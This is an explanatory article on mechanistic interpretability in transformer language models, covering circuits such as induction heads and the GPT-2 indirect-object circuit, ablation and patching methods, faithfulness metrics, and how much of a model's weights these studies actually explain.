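# Transformer circuits and how much of a language model's weights has been explained

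## What a transformer's weights are and where they sit

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Engineers specify the sequence of multiplications and additions the network performs, but training sets the numbers used in them, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the predictions. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a model can have anything from millions to trillions of them. Someone who has all the weights can run the model without knowing how it arrives at its answers.

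Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies this problem, and its circuits programme tries to work out from a model's weights which algorithms the model runs. A circuit is a set of model parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have described many circuits, but it is harder to say how much of any one model they explain, because this can be measured as a share of the weights or as a share of the model's predictive skill, and the two shares can differ.

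The programme began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It found units that each respond to curves of one orientation, then examined the weights leading into such a unit from a simpler curve detector one step earlier. These weights form a five-by-five grid, one for each relative position in the image, and the positive ones lie along a curve. The weights therefore show that the later unit becomes active when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. As a check, the team set the weights by hand to follow this pattern and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. They also reported that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights feeding the same units.

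In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to language models. They aimed to reverse-engineer a transformer much as a programmer turns a compiled program, which hardly anyone can read, back into source code. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly calls the weights "neural code". Elhage and colleagues began with toy models of at most two layers, which lacked one of the two main components of a normal transformer, and said that a full account of a large model remained a very long way off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists complete understanding as one of six directions that researchers now pursue.

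### From text to prediction

A transformer's parts are easiest to see in a small, ordinary model. For *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained one with four layers and about 67 million weights on a public collection of text to study how its weights could be decomposed.

The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This model has 50,277 possible tokens. Its embedding is a table with a row of 768 numbers for each token, and that row becomes the starting vector at the token's position in the text. The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector is a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream.

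The numbers in the residual stream are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text, while the weights stay the same. Much interpretability research studies activations because they show what information is present at some point in the computation. Explaining how the model produced that information also requires looking at the weights.

Each layer has two components, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the residual stream, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

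h′ = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attention<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>)

h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h′ + MLP<sub>ℓ</sub>(h′)

Each block adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is already there. After four layers, the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of eight blocks, so researchers can ask how much each block contributed to a prediction.

Attention blocks move information from one position to another. In this model, each block contains six heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into 128 numbers, and the key matrix does the same for the current position and every earlier one. The head multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and sums the products to get a score for each position. The softmax function then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The value matrix extracts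 128 numbers from each position, and the head averages these in those proportions. The output matrix turns the average back into 768 numbers and adds them to the stream. For example, a head can copy the fact that an angle bracket is open to a position several tokens later, where it helps predict whether a closing bracket comes next. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and outputs determine what it carries over. Much of the mathematics of heads relies on this separation.

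The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of 3,072 neurons, each with 768 incoming weights, one for each number in the residual stream. A neuron multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, and passes the total through a fixed curve that flattens negative totals to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales the neuron's 768 outgoing weights, and the MLP adds these scaled weights to the stream. Without the curve, the MLP's two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the block could do far less.

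The unembedding sits at the top. It compares the final vector with a list of 768 numbers for each token, producing 50,277 scores, and converts these into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues considered a model with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Every transformer also has this direct path, alongside what the layers add.

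Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For one prediction it is

loss = −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

and researchers average it over a large amount of text. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. A model that gave the right token probability 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that gave it a half would score 0.69. Blind guessing among 50,277 tokens costs about 10.8 nats. The four-layer model reaches 2.71 on text held back from training, which, read in nats as is customary, corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen for the right token.

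### Counting the weights

These dimensions are enough to count all the model's weights by hand. Six heads with 128 numbers each make 768, so a layer's query matrices, stacked together, form a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 weights. The stacked key, value and output matrices are each the same size. The MLP has one matrix leading into its neurons and one leading out, each 768 by 3,072. The embedding and unembedding share one table (called tying), so it counts once.

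| Part | Matrices | Weights per layer | Weights in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 per layer, 768 × 768 | 2,359,296 | 9,437,184 | 14% |
| MLP | 2 per layer, 768 × 3,072 | 4,718,592 | 18,874,368 | 28% |
| Tied embedding | 1, 50,277 × 768 | – | 38,612,736 | 58% |
| Total | 25 | 7,077,888 | 66,924,288 | 100% |

The sums match Bushnaq and colleagues' rounded figures of 28 million for the layers and 67 million overall. The table omits the scale factors in the rescaling steps and any constant terms. Together, these come to about 35,000 at most in a standard design.

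More than half of this model's weights are in a lookup table for its vocabulary. Bushnaq and colleagues left that table out when they split the model's weights into simpler pieces, so their decomposition covers 24 matrices, which hold 42% of the weights. That choice is reasonable because the layers do the computing, but a percentage of "the model" means little unless the reader knows whether the total includes the table.

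The embedding's share of the weights shrinks as models get larger, because the embedding grows in proportion to the width of the residual stream, whereas the layers grow with the square of the width and also with their number. In the usual design, where the MLP is four times as wide as the stream, a model with L layers and width d has about 12 × L × d² weights in its layers. With 96 layers, the depth of OpenAI's GPT-3, and a width of 12,288, the layers hold some 174 billion weights, and an embedding table for 50,277 tokens makes up about a third of one per cent of the total. Attention has a third of the weights and the MLPs have two thirds, the figure Elhage and colleagues give for a standard transformer. Their methods worked for attention, but many heads interact with MLPs, so they concluded that they could explain less than a third of the weights.

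Newer designs put an even larger share of their weights in the MLPs. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention, used in Meta's Llama 3, in which several heads share keys and values and so need fewer weights. The larger shift comes from mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and send each token through only a few. If each layer of the 67-million-parameter model had eight experts, each the size of its current MLP, and used two per token, MLPs would account for 94% of the layer's weights, and each token would use about 29% of the layer's weights. This complicates circuits research, because a study of a few dozen prompts may never use some of the experts.

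A count of this kind is somewhat artificial because it treats each weight as a separate item. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, turning all its vectors together in their 768-dimensional space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate. Practically all of the 67 million numbers change, yet the model gives exactly the same predictions. In real models, however, individual coordinates of the stream do stand out, according to a 2023 report in Anthropic's research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which provisionally attributed this to the training algorithm. A rotation does not change the product of one neuron's outgoing weights with a later neuron's incoming weights. This product, called a virtual weight, gives the strength of the direct connection between the two neurons, and it is a better candidate for explanation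 than any single entry in a matrix.

### Features, superposition and ablation

Understanding a connection requires knowing what it connects. The circuits programme calls the connected things features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many activations. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are features that coincide with single neurons. In language models, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream associated with refusing a request, and pushing the activations along it makes a refusal more or less likely. Barez and colleagues require a direction to predict the property and to change the behaviour when it is altered. They add that a direction that meets both requirements may still be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

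Many neurons don't correspond to a single feature. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to activate it as strongly as possible contained whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, so the neuron was not responding to a subtle similarity between cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

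The leading explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Olah and colleagues saw what looked like a case of it in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. In two dimensions, for example, three arrows of length one, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart, can each stand for a feature. When only the first feature is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A neuron that discards negative values removes both false readings, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. When two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works best for features that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs.

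High-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and transformers seem to benefit from that room. In the four-layer model, 12,288 neurons communicate through a stream of 768 dimensions, or sixteen neurons per dimension. But superposition is still a disputed hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though there are enough neurons for every feature.

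To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing it and watching what changes. They can set the part's output to zero or replace it with an average value, and the choice affects the result, because an average preserves whatever the part contributes on every input. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their model the text "< u , v", it assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. They then removed two small pieces of the MLP matrices in the last two layers. The probability fell to 0.158 without the first piece, 0.243 without the second, and 0.046 without either. Both pieces matter for this prediction, but the separate losses of 0.389 and 0.304 add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability. Adding up the effects of single ablations therefore does not give the share of a behaviour explained.

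## How a circuit is found and what it covers

Ablation can show that an attention head matters without showing what it does, but researchers can often work that out from the head's weights. Elhage and colleagues developed a way to read these weights in models with attention blocks but no MLPs, and the early studies of circuits in ordinary language models adopted their notation.

### A model as a sum of paths

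A head's four matrices only ever act in pairs. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the residual stream at the current position and x<sub>j</sub> the stream at that position or an earlier one. Multiplying the query by the key gives

score(i, j) = x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> W<sub>K</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

where <sup>T</sup> swaps rows and columns. The query and key matrices therefore matter only through their product, W<sub>QK</sub> = W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>. This product determines where the head attends, meaning which positions get a large proportion in its average. What the head carries over likewise depends only on W<sub>OV</sub> = W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>.

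Since every block adds to the stream, the output of a one-layer model is a sum with one term for each route from input to output:

logits(i) = W<sub>U</sub>W<sub>E</sub>t<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sup>h</sup><sub>ij</sub> W<sub>U</sub>W<sup>h</sup><sub>OV</sub>W<sub>E</sub>t<sub>j</sub>

The logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. W<sub>E</sub> is the embedding, W<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding, and t<sub>i</sub> is a list with a 1 for the token at position i and a 0 for every other token. A<sup>h</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the share of head h's attention that falls on position j. The first term is the direct path, and each of the other terms is a path through one head.

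The head's output-value (OV) circuit, W<sub>U</sub>W<sub>OV</sub>W<sub>E</sub>, is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The query-key (QK) circuit, W<sub>E</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>QK</sub>W<sub>E</sub>, is a table of the same size that shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest ones are easy to read. One head might raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Because the QK circuit determines where the head attends and the OV circuit separately determines how that changes the logits, the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights.

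"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. No algorithm remains to be discovered, but the model's tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

A second layer makes the model more than a set of tables, because its heads read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output. An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two movements of information, as if the model had an extra head. In the two-layer model they studied, ablating these chains barely changed the loss. K-composition mattered much more, because the model's induction heads depended on it.

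### The induction head, step by step

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the name "Dursley" appears in a text as two tokens, "Durs" at position 8 and "ley" at position 9. "Durs" appears again at position 40, and the model has to predict the next token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 9 it copies "Durs" from position 8, so the stream there now holds both the token "ley" and a record that "Durs" preceded it.
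2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from "Durs" at position 40. Its score for position j includes the term e(t<sub>40</sub>)<sup>T</sup> W<sub>QK</sub> W<sup>prev</sup><sub>OV</sub> e(t<sub>j−1</sub>), where e(t) is the embedding of token t and W<sup>prev</sup><sub>OV</sub> belongs to the previous-token head. If the product of the two matrices gives high values for identical tokens and low ones for different tokens, the score is high wherever the preceding token was "Durs".
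3. If position 9 scores 8 and the other 39 positions score 0, the softmax gives position 9 e<sup>8</sup> / (e<sup>8</sup> + 39), or about 99% of the attention.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token at position 9, which raises the logit of "ley".

The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues gave the model the same random sequence of tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads attended to the right places. The weights also had the matching and copying structure that steps 2 and 4 require. The real circuit was somewhat more complicated. After publication, the team found a bug in the code behind one diagram, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

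### Patching and the indirect-object circuit

A deeper model with MLPs has too many paths to write out, and because MLPs are nonlinear, the paths can't be analyzed simply by multiplying matrices. Researchers therefore intervene on activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one crucial respect, replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how the prediction changes. Path patching changes only what a head passes to chosen later components.

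Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over prompts built from 15 templates, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no answer stood out.

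The researchers worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they found three "name mover" heads that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. They then patched the inputs to those heads' queries and found four more heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These four rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". Some of these earlier heads are induction heads, which here supply the position of the first "John" rather than a next token. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

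If the model works this way, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from under 1%. An extra mention of "John" did not cause a similar increase.

The final circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues set three tests for it. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C outputs its mean over the comparison prompts, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model.

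- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay close when both lose the same set of heads, K. The gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.
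- **Minimality** requires every head to matter once some set of others is gone. Each of the 26 did, though some by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The failure on completeness is serious because it means the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. Measuring faithfulness could not have revealed this, and a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads was about as faithful. The study also did not explain the MLPs. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, though removing any one of them did little damage.

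### Backup heads and copy suppression

The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, though they had expected the task to fail. Eight other heads, which normally do little to move the name, supplied it instead. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes single ablations unreliable. A part can look unimportant because others compensate when it is removed, and those backup parts also look unimportant if they are tested while the original part is still in place.

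*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how poorly single ablation identifies these eight backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one places a backup above another candidate head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing the intact model with one that lacks the name movers raises this to 94%. This comparison requires already knowing the main heads, so it is more useful for completing a circuit than for discovering one.

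Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads and guessed that they hedge the model's predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, L10H7, in *Copy Suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model favour "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", such a head has nothing to suppress, so it stops lowering the logit of "Mary", which offsets part of the damage. The two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task.

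The rest is less settled. McDougall and colleagues thought that the backup heads use a different mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single rule for both. Instead of deleting a signal, they vary its strength λ, from 1 in the intact model through 0 to −1, where it is reversed. A later part's contribution then follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

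"Own" is what the part contributes regardless of the signal, and a negative γ means that the part contributes more as the signal weakens. If "own" equals −γ, the part contributes nothing in the intact model and would look like a dormant backup, although nothing in it switches on when the signal weakens. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes, and the other three did not fit. The idea therefore accounts for much of the self-repair in this circuit.

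The work on L10H7 is also relevant to coverage because it describes the head's role on ordinary text, not just on a single template. McDougall and colleagues began with the weights. In the OV table, 84.7% of tokens are among the ten tokens the head suppresses most when it attends to them. In the QK table, 95.7% of token predictions attend most strongly to the predicted token itself.

They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own logit. KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, told them how much this changed the model's predictions:

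effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result, 76.9%, is a share of one head's direct effect on predictions, averaged over text like GPT-2's training data. It is not the share of the head's weights that the team explained. The test also left the head's attention proportions unchanged, and McDougall and colleagues say they cannot predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a token.

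### How far to trust the scores

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit came from one way of running the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried others. They ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, used activations from a single comparison prompt instead of an average, or stopped distinguishing between token positions. The scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, to above 100%, where its margin in favour of the right name is larger than the full model's. Ablating connections at specific positions, which most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, gave a median well over 100%. Scores also varied greatly between prompts, so a good average partly reflects high and low scores cancelling out.

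These differences partly reflect what counts as part of the task, not just measurement noise. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so a proposed circuit could be checked against it. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes that information and breaks the model, while replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, replacing GPT-2's activations with their average over the comparison prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the indirect-object circuit explains only which name the model chooses.

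Methods that search for circuits automatically have the same problem. ACDC patches each connection in turn, from output to input, and discards those that hardly affect the result. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that removes as many parts as possible while keeping the predictions similar. EAP-IG estimates each part's effect instead of testing parts one at a time. It multiplies the difference in a part's activation between two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the result is to that activation, and averages this over several points between the prompts.

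These methods save a lot of labour, but they can find different circuits for the same task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and a related method to six tasks in five models of about two to four billion parameters. They measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

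*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the example prompts with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically found indirect-object circuits that contain 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. Circuits this small may leave out too much, so the result counts against the automatic method more than against the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand.

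### A model with only one task

Much of this difficulty arises because a language model uses the same parts for many things. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, avoided it by training a one-layer transformer only to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The model's dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, not many more than a single attention head has in GPT-2 small.

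The model does the sum by rotation. The embedding represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle w<sub>k</sub>a, where w<sub>k</sub> = 2πk/113, so counting up to 113 goes round a circle k times and ends where it began. The attention and MLP blocks combine the two inputs with the standard identity

cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b)) = cos(w<sub>k</sub>a) cos(w<sub>k</sub>b) − sin(w<sub>k</sub>a) sin(w<sub>k</sub>b)

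and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights then give each possible answer c a logit close to a weighted sum of cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a + b − c)) over five values of k. Every one of these cosines equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single k, some wrong answer would reach 0.998 and be hard to tell from the right one, but the near misses for different values of k fall on different numbers, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

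Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and then tested it. The map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each k. When they kept only the part of the neurons' output along those ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed that part, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of random guessing among 113 answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single k explained more than 85% of the variation in activation, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by 3%.

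This is much stronger evidence than the indirect-object circuit has, since it covers every possible input and the MLP as well as the attention heads. The team claims to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but not every weight has an explanation, as the other 79 neurons did not meet the 85% standard. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other mathematical operations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers found different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same addition, so the result does not carry over to every network that learns the task.

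### How much of GPT-2 small the circuit covers

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide and each of its 144 heads works with 64, so each of a head's four matrices has 768 × 64 entries. The indirect-object circuit then accounts for

26 heads × 4 × 768 × 64 = 5,111,808 weights

or about 4% of the model. The same circuit contains 18% of the heads. Wang and colleagues themselves give a figure of 1.1%, because they count each head separately at each token position and include only the positions where it takes part. None of these percentages is wrong, but they have different denominators. Even a study that explained all 144 heads would reach only 23% of the weights, since the rest are almost all in the MLPs and the embedding.

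The 4% is an upper bound on the share of the model's weights that the circuit explains, because it counts all of a head's weights even if only one of the head's roles is known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, so what a name mover does in sentences about shops and drinks may be a small part of what it does in general. Of the 26 heads, only L10H7 has a main role that is known across ordinary text, and it has just 0.16% of the model's weights. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the model needs to do the task.

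Circuits can overlap, so their shares of the model cannot be added, and 25 circuits of this size would not necessarily cover all of it. If two circuits of 26 parts each had an overlap of 0.56, the average Li and Subramani found, they would share about 19 parts and cover about 33 in total instead of 52. Most of the shared parts in the model they examined most closely were whole MLP blocks. Removing the circuit for one task also hurt other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did, so we can infer little about what a part does specifically for a task from its presence in that task's circuit.

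Circuits made of single MLP neurons were more specific to their tasks than circuits made of larger units, but less consistent across examples of the same task. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Li and Subramani found preliminary signs that circuits built from learned features, the units of the more recent attribution graphs, do not solve this problem either.

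## What it means to say that a weight has been explained

Researchers who say they have explained a weight may mean that they have located it in a circuit, described in words what its unit does, predicted its effect on new inputs, or replaced it with their explanation without making the model worse. The first of these four claims is the weakest, and the 4% figure for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small counts weights only in that sense.

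Some of these claims hold much better than others for the head L10H7. It is in the circuit, and the description "copy suppressor" loosely covers all 196,608 of its weights. Prediction and replacement succeeded only in part, and the test that gave McDougall and colleagues their figure of 76.9% still used the head's original query and key weights, which are half the total.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, and treat a description as a hypothesis until someone tests it. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a model's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, a label such as "name mover" is worth little unless it lets people predict something they would otherwise have got wrong. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this directly:

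gain = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

An explanation can seem informative without improving predictions at all. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to find out what had caused language models' unexpected behaviour, and tested whether agents could predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Those tools describe activations, so explanations of weights might still do better.

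A replacement can reproduce a model's answers perfectly and explain nothing, even though replacement looks like the most demanding claim. A table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers as Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition model without showing that the model uses rotation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this agreement behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. The table fails that test because it has no intermediate steps.

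### Choosing the denominator

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as explained, the percentage explained would depend on the denominator. Suppose someone fully explained every MLP neuron in one layer of the 67-million-parameter model. They would have explained 7% of the model's weights, 17% of the weights in its layers, or 25% of its neurons.

A small share of a model's neurons could be almost any share of the neurons active on a given token. Suppose that 100 of the model's 12,288 neurons are active on every token, and that each token activates 200 neurons in total. Explaining only those 100 would cover 0.8% of the model's neurons but half of those active on any token. The larger figure is more useful to someone following what the model does with a particular text, but it is misleading to someone worried about rare behaviour, because the neurons that matter there may be among the other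 12,188.

The share of a language model's behaviours that has been explained is harder to define, because nobody has a list of everything a model does. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing one behaviour in advance. They define behavioural coverage as the share of prompts on which a set of the model's parts has an effect above some threshold. The researcher chooses both the prompts and the threshold, so a high score depends on those choices as well as on the model.

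Loss has a natural unit, the nat, but turning it into a percentage requires a baseline:

loss recovered = (L<sub>ablated</sub> − L<sub>replaced</sub>) / (L<sub>ablated</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>)

L<sub>original</sub> is the loss of the intact model, L<sub>replaced</sub> is its loss when the explanation replaces a component, and L<sub>ablated</sub> is its loss when that component is removed. If these are 2.71, 3.00 and 4.00 nats, removing the component adds 1.29 nats of loss, and the replacement recovers 1.00 of them, or 78%. If the baseline is instead the 10.8 nats of blind guessing, the same replacement recovers 96%, but most of that comes from parts of the model that were not replaced.

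### Why a single attention weight has no meaning of its own

A count of explained weights also assumes that each weight is something one could explain. For attention heads this is false. A head's output at position i is

output<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

where A<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attention on position j. Let M be any invertible matrix of the right size, meaning that some matrix M<sup>−1</sup> undoes it. Change W<sub>V</sub> to MW<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> to W<sub>O</sub>M<sup>−1</sup>. Because each A<sub>ij</sub> is a single number, M can move outside the sum, where it cancels:

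W<sub>O</sub>M<sup>−1</sup> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> MW<sub>V</sub>x<sub>j</sub> = W<sub>O</sub>M<sup>−1</sup>M Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub>x<sub>j</sub> = W<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

The output is the same for every input. For a small case, take a head that works with two numbers and whose value and output matrices are both

(1 0; 0 1)

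with a semicolon between the rows. If M is (1 5; 0 1), its inverse is (1 −5; 0 1). The new value matrix has a 5 where it used to have a 0, the new output matrix has a −5 in the same place, and their product has not changed. Anyone who had explained the old 0 as "this head ignores the second number here" would now have to explain a 5, in a model that behaves identically.

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the general result that the attention output determines only the product of the value and output matrices. In GPT-2 small, M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that one can choose almost freely. The two matrices have 98,304 entries between them, but their product depends on only 94,208 independent numbers. The surplus is only 4%, but it is spread across all the entries, so the product doesn't fix the value of any single entry.

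The query and key matrices have the same freedom in GPT-2, but less in most newer models, which use rotary position embedding. This method rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that the only changes that then leave every attention score the same are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For a head whose queries and keys have 128 numbers each, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Position encoding does not affect the value and output matrices, which keep their full freedom.

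A neuron's weights are far more constrained, because the MLP applies its curve to each neuron separately. If one mixed the incoming weights of two neurons, the curve would act on the mixture, and changing the outgoing weights generally couldn't undo the result. One can still reorder the neurons without changing the MLP's output, and in some designs one can also rescale them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the SwiGLU neurons in Meta's Llama models, which have two sets of incoming weights, allow one to double the set that bypasses the curve and halve the outgoing weights. Neither reordering nor rescaling changes the proportions within each set of incoming weights. Rotating the whole residual stream does change the individual weights, but it also changes the values they multiply to match, so the neuron responds to the same things.

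For attention, the things to explain are therefore the two products, W<sub>QK</sub> and W<sub>OV</sub>, which *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats as the standard description of a head. The arbitrariness of single weights can affect even tools that never inspect them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down changes the size of the gradients for each, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model still computes the same function.

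### Four hard cases

"It does nothing" is an adequate explanation of a weight only if the weight can be deleted together with all the others that have the same explanation, with no measurable effect on any kind of input that the claim covers. Deleting the weight alone is not a sufficient test. If a million weights each lower the loss by a millionth of a nat and their effects add up, deleting any one of them is undetectable, but deleting them all raises the loss by one nat. The joint effect can also be much larger than the sum of the individual effects, as backup heads show. Weights that do pass the joint test may exist in large numbers, as interference between overlapping features.

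Many heads, perhaps most, have one known job and several unknown ones. Counting all of such a head's weights as explained would be too generous, but counting none would ignore a real result. Researchers also cannot assign a fraction of the weights to the known job, because the same weights take part in all the jobs. They can instead report the share of the head's effect that the known job accounts for on a stated body of text, as McDougall and colleagues did. This share may be near 100% on prompts about shops and drinks and close to zero on computer code.

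A weight could also do nothing except make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is", though models seldom store a fact so neatly. Once we know what triggers this weight and which token it promotes, we have fully explained it, and the explanation passes all four tests. But it doesn't help us explain any other weight. A model with a million such weights would need a million such explanations, and the resulting list would not describe an algorithm.

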